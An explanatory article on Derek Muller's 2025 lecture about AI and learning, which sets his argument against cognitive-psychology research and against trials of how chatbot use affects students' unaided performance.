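# Derek Muller's talks on what people get wrong about AI and learning

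## Derek Muller, his talk and the psychology it draws on

In April 2025 Derek Muller, a science filmmaker with a doctorate in physics education, gave a public lecture on what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to education. He argued that people become skilled through repeated mental effort, that students who let AI do this work for them may fail to learn, and that AI will not revolutionize education. Most of the lecture was about the psychology of learning, which is the basis for his worry about AI.

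Muller grew up in Canada, took a degree in engineering physics at Queen's University in Ontario, and moved to Australia to study filmmaking, but enrolled for a doctorate at the University of Sydney instead. In his thesis, *Designing Effective Multimedia for Physics Education* (2008), he examined what makes a physics video teach its viewers anything. According to *An element of truth*, a profile in the university's alumni magazine, he studied how first-year students' test scores differed after they watched his teaching videos, and became convinced that a video has to address the misconceptions its viewers already hold. The publication list of Veritasium, his YouTube channel, includes a 2008 paper on cognitive load, the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity to hold new information in mind. He returned to that idea in the lecture seventeen years later. Muller also lectured to first-year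 physics students at the University of Technology Sydney and taught at a tutoring company, a job he gave up to make videos. He started Veritasium in 2011, and by December 2026 it had more than 21 million subscribers.

### The lecture at the Perimeter Institute

Muller spoke at the Perimeter Institute, a center for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario, at 7 p.m. on 7 April 2025. His slides are in the institute's archive (Muller, 2025, *Public Talk*). The lecture was part of both Perimeter Presents, a series for general audiences, and the institute's Theory + AI Symposium, held on 7 and 8 April. The Perimeter Institute (2025) described the symposium's theme as the promise of AI to speed up theoretical physics. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic. Muller's subject differed somewhat from theirs. He admitted at the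 outset that he had wanted to "shoehorn" AI into a talk about education, which was what he really cared about.

Muller (2025) opened his lecture, posted online on 9 April as *What Everyone Gets Wrong About AI and Learning*, with a clip of an AI tutor helping a boy find the hypotenuse of a triangle, which he called impressive. He then went through earlier technologies whose promoters had expected a revolution in education, a theme he had already covered in a Veritasium video, and asked the audience why people do not learn and why those revolutions never came. The long middle of the lecture dealt with thinking, memory and practice, and what they imply for teachers. He turned to the role of AI only near the end, and spent a few minutes on it before returning to his two questions. Peco and Ruth Gaskovski, who were in the audience, also note this balance in School of the Unconformed's *Learning,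 Fast and Slow*. They had expected cheerleading for AI in the classroom, but heard an account of how people think.

About fifteen people then asked questions, and Muller's answers covered much that the lecture had left open. One person asked whether it matters if a student gets an answer from a chatbot rather than from books. Muller saw no real difference as long as the chatbot is accurate, since searching through books only takes longer. Another asked whether schools should keep chatbots away from younger students. Muller replied that students would have to do some writing in class without AI, and compared this to exams that allow calculators in one part and forbid them in another. So he accepts students using AI, except for the part of the work they would have learned from.

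This appears to be Muller's only documented talk on AI and education from 2024 or 2025, so his position has to be pieced together from the lecture and the answers that followed it.

### Fast and slow thinking

Muller took his psychology mainly from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the best-selling book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman sorts mental processes into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort, such as recognizing a face. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort, such as multiplying 13 by 17.

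To show the two at work, Muller played a clip in which he put a well-known puzzle to people in Los Angeles. A toy bat and a toy ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat's price is a dollar higher than the ball's. What is the price of the ball? The people in the clip answered in unison: 10 cents. A line of algebra shows that they were wrong. Call the price of the ball x, in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two prices add up to 1.10:

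x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The tempting answer, 10 cents, comes from subtracting a dollar from $1.10, which would be correct if the bat cost a dollar rather than a dollar more than the ball.

Muller was sure these people could have worked out the answer, and he did not think they were stupid. In his account, the number 10 came into their heads while they listened. It sounded right, and nobody checked it. He presented the two systems as characters, an idea he borrowed from Kahneman. System 2 was the lazy one, who could catch the mistake but would rather not make the effort.

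A second clip shows a man checking his answer late. Muller asked two men in the street how long the Earth takes to go around the Sun. They conferred and settled on a day, and the conversation moved on to other questions. Muller later noticed that one of the men had gone quiet and was plainly thinking, so he waited. The man then announced, with some shock, that it takes a year. He had known this all along but had not stopped to recall it. Muller advised learning to tell when a quick answer will do and when it needs checking, since thinking slowly about everything would be exhausting.

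Psychologists still use this distinction, though many would qualify it more than Muller did. Kahneman himself called the two systems fictitious characters and did not mean that the brain has two corresponding parts. A common objection is that the distinction divides thinking too neatly. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features usually assigned to System 1, such as speed, lack of awareness and lack of intention, often fail to occur together. A practiced typist, for instance, hits the keys quickly and without attending to each one, yet types on purpose. The bat-and-ball problem also fits the scheme less well than it seems to. In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer under time pressure and then let them reconsider. Many of those who finished with the right answer had given it the first time, so they had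 not needed slow thinking to correct a mistake.

Other psychologists defend a narrower version. In 2013, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed that the defining difference is whether a process needs working memory, and treated speed and the other features as usual accompaniments. This version is enough for Muller's argument, which requires only that practice makes a task less demanding. His argument would still hold if that happened gradually, with no sharp line between the two systems.

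### Working memory and long-term memory

Working memory holds the few pieces of new information that a person can use at one time. Multiplying 13 by 17 mentally tests that limit. One way is to work out 13 × 10 = 130, remember that number while working out 13 × 7 = 91, and then add the two to get 221. Anyone who forgets the 130 has to start again. Long-term memory is lasting stored knowledge. Muller placed his System 1 character in a library to suggest that quick answers draw on this knowledge. His example was the basic times tables, which he assumed everyone in the room knew without thinking. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 spends no effort on it, which leaves more working memory for the rest of the problem.

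Muller cited a classic paper on the size of working memory, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which the psychologist George Miller published in 1956 (Muller gave the date as 1955). Muller took from it that people can handle about seven new items at once, and added that later research had lowered the estimate to about four. The lower figure comes mainly from Nelson Cowan, who argued in 2001 that people reach seven by rehearsing or grouping the items, and manage only three to five when they can do neither. Both figures describe what a person can hold at one moment, not how much they can take in over an hour, so a teacher cannot use them directly to decide how many new ideas to include in a lesson.

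Muller then demonstrated the limit with an exercise that Kahneman also describes in his book. A few digits appear briefly and vanish. The person has to say them back in time with a steady beat, adding one to each. Muller's digits were 5491, and the correct response is 6502:

- 5 becomes 6
- 4 becomes 5
- 9 becomes 0, because 9 + 1 = 10 and only the last digit counts
- 1 becomes 2

Each sum is easy, but it is hard to do one while remembering the digits still to come, and the beat leaves no time to recover a forgotten digit. Muller chose the digits and performed the task himself, so the audience saw how it works more than how hard it is. He suggested making it harder by using five or six digits, or by adding three instead of one. With the same four digits, adding three gives 8724.

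Muller told the audience that this effort makes the heart beat a little faster, the skin sweat a little and the pupils widen. He had filmed friends' eyes up close as they did the add-one task. One friend was given the digits 43972, for which the correct response is 54083. In his reading of the footage, the pupil was widest around the middle of the task, when his friend was changing one digit and still had others to remember, and shrank again toward the end. A few clips of friends do not establish the effect, but Kahneman had used pupil size to measure mental effort in laboratory experiments in the 1960s.

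In Muller's account, working memory hardly grows with practice, but long-term memory does. A person who has stored a great deal about a subject has less to work out from scratch, which explains how experts can do the things he marvels at despite the narrow limit on working memory.

### The argument in five premises

Muller moved between clips, jokes and advice for teachers, and never set his case out as a formal argument. It comes down to five premises:

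1. Skill rests on long-term memory. Muller denied that there is any general skill of thinking or problem solving. What experts have, he said, is a large web of knowledge about one field, which is why a good physicist need not be good at chess.
2. Effort builds that memory. A learner has to work through the material slowly and deliberately, again and again, before any of it becomes automatic. Muller called this effortful practice.
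3. AI can remove the effort. Muller has four children, the eldest of them eight at the time, and he asked what would make them write a hundred essays when a machine can write every one.
4. Lack of information was never the main obstacle to learning. A hundred years ago books already contained what students needed, and most people with access to them still learned little on their own.
5. Learning depends on other people. Teachers and fellow students give a learner a reason to do the work, and they notice when it does not get done.

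Muller concluded from the first three premises that AI may undermine learning, depending on what students use it for. He was glad to have AI give immediate feedback, offer a hint, or ask a student fifty questions about a period of Canadian history, since in each case the student still does the thinking. He cited no study of AI's effect on learning. He supported the first two premises with research on memory and expertise, and the third with his own reasoning about what students will do with a tool that can finish their assignments.

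His other conclusion, that AI will not revolutionize education, comes from the fourth and fifth premises. He said without qualification that none of the technologies he had listed, including AI, would ever do so. This could be true even if his fear about lost effort proved unfounded. If a company built an AI tutor that made students do all the work themselves, most students would, in Muller's view, still need someone to make them sit down with it and keep going. He was less certain that a human has to fill this role. When an audience member asked whether friendship with a humanlike AI would count as social interaction, Muller replied that a machine natural enough to feel like another person might be a very powerful teacher, and that he did not know how much it matters to a learner that the person is real.

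## How Muller says people become skilled

Muller's first premise, that skill rests on long-term memory, depends on what psychologists call chunking, which means treating several pieces of information as one familiar unit so that they take up less working memory. He showed it with the digits from his add-one exercise, 5491. Reversed, they make 1945, and anyone who knows that the Second World War ended that year can remember one date instead of four digits. Readers do the same with words, which they rarely take in letter by letter. Muller supposed that many people in the room saw even the Schrödinger equation, a central equation of quantum mechanics, as a single item. A beginner would have to hold each unfamiliar symbol in working memory separately.

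### What chess masters remember

Muller's main evidence was a classic experiment on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, so their strength had to come from something else. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds, hid it, and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, a master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

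Chase and Simon explained the master's performance by chunking. The players put pieces down in quick bursts with pauses between them, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk. If a master can remember 20 pieces but has room for only about five chunks, each chunk must hold about four pieces. Muller likewise concluded that masters have ordinary memories but have seen a great many chessboards.

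Muller spoke of "novices" and "masters", but the experiment had one player at each level, and each tried to remember only four random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, looked at 13 such experiments. Herbert Simon had also worked on the original. In 12 of the 13, the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest did. The exception was the 1973 experiment, in which the master averaged two pieces and the beginner three. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points above another, who should score about 91 percent against them, remembers about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real positions.

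So Muller was wrong to say that masters do no better than novices on random boards, but the correction supports his premise. Even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who has stored more patterns will notice more of them. Gobet and Simon got the same result from a computer model that had learned chunks from real games. The effect also appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples of chess players, musicians, programmers and others. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.29 after they adjusted for weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

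### Whether thinking is a general skill

Muller went on to argue from the random boards that "there is no general thinking skill". The chess experiment cannot establish this much broader claim, because remembering where pieces stood is different from reasoning. Research on transfer, the use of a skill outside the setting in which someone learned it, is more relevant. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, such as algebra helping with geometry, from far transfer, such as algebra helping with Chinese.

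Most of this research supports Muller. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reviewed meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess lessons, covering almost 22,000 people. They found near transfer but almost no far transfer. The raw far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). It dropped to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies whose comparison group did some other activity. Only three chess samples met that standard, so the chess result is less certain.

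Even arithmetic can fail to carry over from one setting to another. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all calculated well at work, but they could not do equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form schools use. Schoolchildren with no market experience had the opposite trouble, and only 1 percent of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

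Muller also mentioned the 1980s hope that children who learned to program a turtle on a computer screen would become better at reasoning in general. He said they became better only at programming the turtle. The evidence here is less one-sided. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer (2021), in *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code*, reported an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations in skills other than coding, with larger gains in creative thinking and mathematics than in reading. The average gain was about 0.15 in studies whose comparison group was learning something else. They think that skills learned through coding do not transfer automatically and that teachers have to teach for transfer.

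The effect of schooling as a whole is the hardest finding for Muller to accommodate. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, with benefits in every broad category of ability they examined. Psychologists have not settled whether schooling improves some general ability or many separate skills that IQ tests happen to sample. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if there were no general ability at all.

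Muller acknowledged that particular skills might transfer. His argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that practice in one field is a poor substitute for practice in another. A student who never writes essays, for example, will not learn to write them by doing puzzles. Research on transfer supports this weaker claim.

### Three kinds of cognitive load

The second premise is that effort builds long-term memory. To explain which effort is worth making, Muller used cognitive load theory, which the Australian educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. It divides that load into three kinds:

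- Intrinsic load comes from the material. F = ma looks simple to a physicist, but a new student has to think about force, mass and acceleration at once, and each is a difficult idea.
- Extraneous load comes from anything that uses up attention without helping, such as a badly arranged diagram, an uncomfortable seat or someone chewing nearby.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into learning itself, such as noticing a pattern that will be useful in later problems.

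Muller told teachers to eliminate extraneous cognitive load, limit intrinsic load and increase germane load. His most practical advice was about intrinsic load. He said a lecturer who introduces four to six new concepts in one lesson will lose people. Music teachers start beginners on tunes they already know, so they don't have to work out the rhythm from the page. A harpist he knows practices a piece exactly as written, but slowly enough to think about what every finger is doing.

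His third piece of advice is shakier, because in 2010 Sweller stopped treating germane load as a separate kind of load. In his revision, a task imposes only intrinsic and extraneous load, and "germane" describes the working memory a learner spends on the intrinsic part. Critics had complained that the old scheme could explain any result after the fact, because researchers could call the added load of a more demanding lesson germane if the lesson worked and extraneous if it failed.

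On the revised account, a teacher can remove distractions and get students to direct the freed attention to the material, for example by having them explain why a step in a solution is correct. That is close to what Muller wanted. But the account does not treat germane load as a separate, third kind of load that a teacher can increase, and it gives no reason to expect that making a lesson harder will in itself make students learn more.

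### Muller's doctoral experiments

Muller's own research is a good example of extra load that did help. His doctoral experiments tested whether a physics video should bring up its viewers' misconceptions. There was a case against doing so, since wrong ideas make a video longer and might confuse people. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, made four videos about Newton's first and second laws, using a book pushed across a table, a juggling ball and a toy car on a ramp:

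- The Exposition was a concise lecture with only correct physics.
- The Extended Exposition added interesting facts that were not on the test.
- The Refutation added common misconceptions and explained what was wrong with them.
- The Dialogue had a student voice the same misconceptions and a tutor talk them through.

One of the misconceptions was that a ball thrown upward carries a force from the hand that gradually runs out. In fact, apart from air resistance, gravity is the only force on the ball once it has left the hand.

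Working online, first-year physics students at the University of Sydney answered 26 multiple-choice questions, watched one of the videos, chosen at random, and answered the same questions again. Of the 678 who took part, 364 remained after the researchers removed those who had not finished, had watched more than one video, had rushed the test or had scored above 95 percent at the start.

| Video | Length (min:sec) | Students | Median score before | Median score after | Mean gain |
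|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 8.5 | 16 | 4.77 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 7.5 | 14 | 4.41 |
| Extended Exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 8 | 12 | 2.41 |
| Exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 8 | 9 | 1.77 |

The Dialogue had an effect of 0.83 standard deviations compared with the Exposition, and the Refutation had an effect of 0.79. These are large effects for videos of about ten minutes. Extra viewing time does not explain them, because the Extended Exposition was as long as the Dialogue and its viewers gained about half as much. Students with little background in physics benefited most. Among the advanced students, the differences were too small to rule out chance, but the misconceptions did them no harm. Muller had earlier compared a dialogue with a lecture on quantum tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it seems to lack the energy to cross. The dialogue worked better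 in that comparison too, according to the blog post *Designing Multimedia for Teaching Concepts in Science* (2012).

Muller and colleagues inferred from the higher scores that the added load had been germane, but they had not measured load. Critics of the old scheme had objected to this kind of reasoning. Whatever the load is called, the experiment supports the idea that viewers learn more when a video makes them confront their own mistakes. But students watched unsupervised, so nobody could be sure they paid attention or worked alone. They also took the second test straight after the video, so the experiment does not show how much they remembered a month later, and Muller's premise is about lasting memory.

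### Worked examples and discovery

Muller recommended giving learners a lot of help at first and then withdrawing it, which teachers call scaffolding. He described a series of problems in which the student does more each time. For example, the student might have to find how far a box moves when someone pushes it from rest across a level floor, against friction.

1. Fully solved. The box has a mass of 2 kg, the push is 10 N and friction is 4 N. The net force is 10 − 4 = 6 N. The acceleration is force divided by mass, 6 ÷ 2 = 3 m/s². The distance covered in 2 seconds is ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 m. The student only has to follow the steps.
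2. Partly solved. The box has a mass of 5 kg, the push is 30 N and friction is 10 N. The teacher supplies the net force, 20 N. The student works out the acceleration, 4 m/s², and the distance covered in 3 seconds, 18 m.
3. Unaided. The box has a mass of 10 kg, the push is 25 N and friction is 5 N. The student gets nothing but the question, and should find that the box moves 25 m in 5 seconds.

A beginner who starts with the third problem has to search for a method while keeping all the numbers in mind, and may get the answer without noticing how the steps fit together. Research supports this approach, as Muller said. In 2023, Christina Barbieri and colleagues combined 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. In 2002, Alexander Renkl and colleagues found that students given examples with steps gradually removed did better on similar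 new problems than students who alternated between complete examples and complete problems. Removing the help is also useful because guidance that helps novices can get in the way of people who already know the method.

Muller thought many classrooms had taken it away too soon. When he was at school, the dominant theory was constructivism, which holds that students actively construct their own knowledge. He agreed with that, but thought some teachers had wrongly concluded that explaining things to students would not work. A student can think hard while sitting still and listening. He called discovery learning "dangerous" when it means handing someone a problem and telling them to figure it out, though he admitted this was a pet peeve.

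In Muller's analogy, a visitor who follows GPS directions through a new city reaches the destination easily but cannot find the way back alone, while one who studies the streets and signs probably can. Muller wanted a balance between the two approaches, with the directions gradually disappearing.

Researchers have argued for two decades over how much guidance students need. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued against discovery learning on the grounds that searching for a solution fills working memory and leaves little for learning. Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that good inquiry teaching includes plenty of guidance, with teachers breaking up the task, giving hints and explaining things when students need it. A meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues in 2011 suggests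 that both sides had a point. Students left to discover things unaided did 0.38 standard deviations worse than students taught explicitly. Those who explored with feedback, worked examples or other support did 0.30 standard deviations better than students taught in other ways.

Ton de Jong and colleagues went further in *Let's Talk Evidence* (2023), arguing that inquiry generally beats direct instruction for understanding concepts and that teachers should combine the two, depending on what students already know and what they are meant to learn. Sweller and others published a rejoinder the next year. The order of problem and explanation also matters. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur found in 2021 that students who struggled with a problem before the teacher explained it did better than students who heard the explanation first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, but the pattern reversed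 in second to fifth grade. So the evidence supports Muller's case against unguided discovery, but it does not show that a solved example should always come first.

### Which difficulties help

Muller said in his lecture that learning is painful, and that people should expect to be bad at something when they start and keep going anyway. This is close to what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls a desirable difficulty, though Muller did not use the term. Such a difficulty slows performance during practice but improves retention later. A difficulty helps only if learners know enough to cope with it and coping makes them do something useful, such as recalling an idea.

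Muller chose a poor example. He described researchers who gave people the three-question test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, some in clear print and some in print that was hard to read. About 90 percent of people made at least one mistake with the clear print, compared with 35 percent with the hard-to-read print. Muller said the struggle to read had activated System 2. Adam Alter and colleagues published the study in 2007, with 40 participants, all Princeton students. With 20 in each group, those percentages would mean that 18 people made a mistake with the clear print and seven with the hard-to-read print.

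The result has not held up. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don’t help people solve math problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Shane Frederick had devised the test. *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016), a guest post on the Learning Scientists' blog, gives the average scores of the more than 7,000 people involved as 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, checked whether the hard font might help only people who are good with numbers, and found that it did not help them either.

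Muller said he was not recommending bad print as a strategy, but he presented the effect as real ten years after the failed replication. In the questions afterward, he complained that much education research does not stand up to scrutiny, partly because researchers want their methods to succeed. The font study would have been a good example, though it comes from psychology. Without the study he loses an illustration, but the premise that effort builds memory has much better support elsewhere.

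Self-testing is one source of that support. In an experiment that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students read a short passage, then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled 81 percent of the ideas, and those who had tested themselves recalled 75 percent. After a week, those who had reread it recalled 42 percent, and those who had tested themselves recalled 56 percent. Muller had used something similar as a lecturer in Sydney. Every minute or two he asked a question, and students in a 400-seat theater held up cards marked A, B, C or D. The chatbot quiz on Canadian history that he suggested is also self-testing.

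Spacing, or spreading practice over time, is another difficulty with good evidence behind it. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor had college students work through ten mathematics problems, either in one session or in two sessions a week apart. The groups scored about the same on a test one week later. After four weeks, those who had spread out their practice got 64 percent right and the others got 32 percent. Muller urged people to practice "again and again" but did not say how far apart the sessions should be. On this evidence, a student who does all the repetitions in one evening may forget much of the material within a month.

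## Whether AI undermines learning by removing effort

Muller's third premise is that AI can remove the effort that builds long-term memory. He said AI can usefully give hints and ask practice questions, but does harm where it "allows you to do the work without doing the work". This undermines learning only if students give AI work they would have learned from and then do worse on their own.

Muller stressed quick feedback more than any other benefit of AI. A harpist hears a wrong note at once and a tennis player sees the ball hit the net, so both can adjust on the next attempt. Stock pickers lack such useful feedback because prices move so randomly in the short term that a good result is little evidence of a good decision. Muller hoped AI could give students feedback as quickly as a harpist gets it, and he liked the idea of using it for drills.

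His main example of harm was the essays his children might never write. He pointed to handwriting, which he thought had got worse because people type. He worried about drawing too, and admitted that the bat and ball on his own slide came from an AI because he can't draw. Someone in the audience replied that many artists work without expecting any reward, and Muller conceded that he should perhaps worry less about art. People who enjoy an activity may keep practicing it whatever a machine can do, so his premise is most plausible for work that students do only because they have to. He believed that students most commonly use AI to do such work, but gave no figures.

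### Searching for information and working on it

Two of Muller's remarks seem to conflict. He saw no harm in asking an accurate chatbot instead of searching through books, yet he also described a traveler who follows GPS directions and cannot find the way back. If people don't learn a route when GPS guides them, it is unclear why getting a quick answer from a chatbot should be harmless.

The remarks are consistent if effort matters only when it exercises the skill the person wants. A traveler who reads the street signs is practicing finding the way, while a student who looks up the formula for kinetic energy in an index is mostly practicing using an index. The student therefore loses little physics practice by getting the formula from a chatbot, but loses a lot by letting the chatbot decide which formula applies and put in the numbers, which is the use that resembles the GPS. The student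 also has to remember something at the end. The blogger marco, in *How humans learn*, compares Muller's worry to the older idea that people can "just Google it", and objects that nobody can draw connections between things they don't know.

This answer works less well when searching is part of the skill. A history student who reads three accounts of a battle has to decide which to believe, but one who reads a chatbot's summary may not have to. In 2024 Matthias Stadler and colleagues asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, some with ChatGPT and others with Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but justified their recommendations less well. The experiment did not test what either group remembered later. Still, it suggests that Muller was too quick to treat searching as only a matter of efficiency.

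### Scores with a chatbot and without it

A student with a chatbot can hand in perfect homework and learn nothing, so a test of Muller's premise has to measure what students can do once the chatbot is gone. Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from lasting learning, and the idea of desirable difficulties rests on that distinction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) credits the distinction to Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, and warns that data on how people use AI mostly record performance and miss lasting learning.

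*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) measured both among nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

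The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with only a textbook and notes, with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied that version with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes. The scores below, out of 100, come from the researchers' estimates of each chatbot's effect.

| How students practiced | Practice score | Exam score without help |
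|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Because exam scores were low to begin with, this drop was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 percent but left exam scores almost unchanged. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

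The ordinary chatbot made many mistakes, so another explanation for the result is that students might have learned its errors. When Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. To test this explanation, they looked at the problems where it tended to get the method wrong. Students who used it did much worse on those problems in practice, but they did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problems than on the others. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main trouble was students using the chatbot as a "crutch".

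The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment does not show what students remembered weeks later. It also covered one subject at one school. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had not expected AI to do harm, and said the hint-giving version was a fairly simple design (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

### Asking for answers and asking for help

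In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot the correct solutions in advance to prevent wrong answers. They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems, the harder ones resembling (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had the chatbot for 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group worked alone throughout. On those last three, the chatbot group got 57 percent right and the other group got 74 percent.

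That first gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the chatbot group, since someone who struggled with fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the chatbot appeared. Among the 585 people who remained, the chatbot group got 71 percent right and the others 77 percent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, about the same as in the Turkish school.

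The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the chatbot group said they had mainly done this, and they got 65 percent right once they were on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent right, almost the same as people who had never had the chatbot. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the ones who wanted answers may already have been less willing to work.

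Most adults have studied fractions before, so a session of about 15 minutes may have affected their effort more than their knowledge. In the second experiment, people who had asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, while those who had worked alone skipped 7 percent. Muller had the same worry about effort in his children's essays.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software engineers learning to use Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Most of the engineers were junior, and all knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

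The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group's average was therefore about 25 percent lower, a larger drop than the 17 percent in Turkey. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to resolve them on their own, which may be how they learned to find them.

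Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
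| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the engineers without AI. This fits Muller's view that getting information from a chatbot is harmless if the learner still does the work. The two people in the last row fit it less well, because they scored highest after letting AI write the code, which Muller might have counted as skipping the work. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, and nobody assigned them to work that way. But their result would make sense if studying a finished solution can replace some of the effort of producing one, as it does with worked examples. In that case the harm comes from accepting a solution without thinking about it, and a student who questions the chatbot's answer closely may lose little.

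Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier studies, similarly warns that general-purpose chatbots can weaken memory and critical thinking when students use them, without scaffolding, to avoid the struggle of learning a skill.

### Trials with gains and a trial with a large loss

Letting students use a chatbot that doesn't withhold answers does not necessarily reduce their learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI however they liked during a learning session scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI than students who had no access, and they were still ahead a week later. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, so AI added roughly a quarter to what students learned without it. Excluding students who broke the rules on AI use reduced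 the estimate to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

Advice can also change how students use AI. In a 2026 field experiment, Sebastian Gallegos found that encouraging university students to use a course chatbot did not improve their midterm results, but guidance on how to learn with it led them to use it more like a tutor and raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Teachers can build such guidance into a course, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised paper exams.

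A trial at the University of Maryland had a very different result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. The university was considering the AI tutor for all 40,000 of its students and wanted a study first, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their course websites in the fall of 2025. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructors selected.

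Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the AI assistant. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Of their requests to the assistant, 73.8 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 percent were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on their own work, the use Muller had most hoped for.

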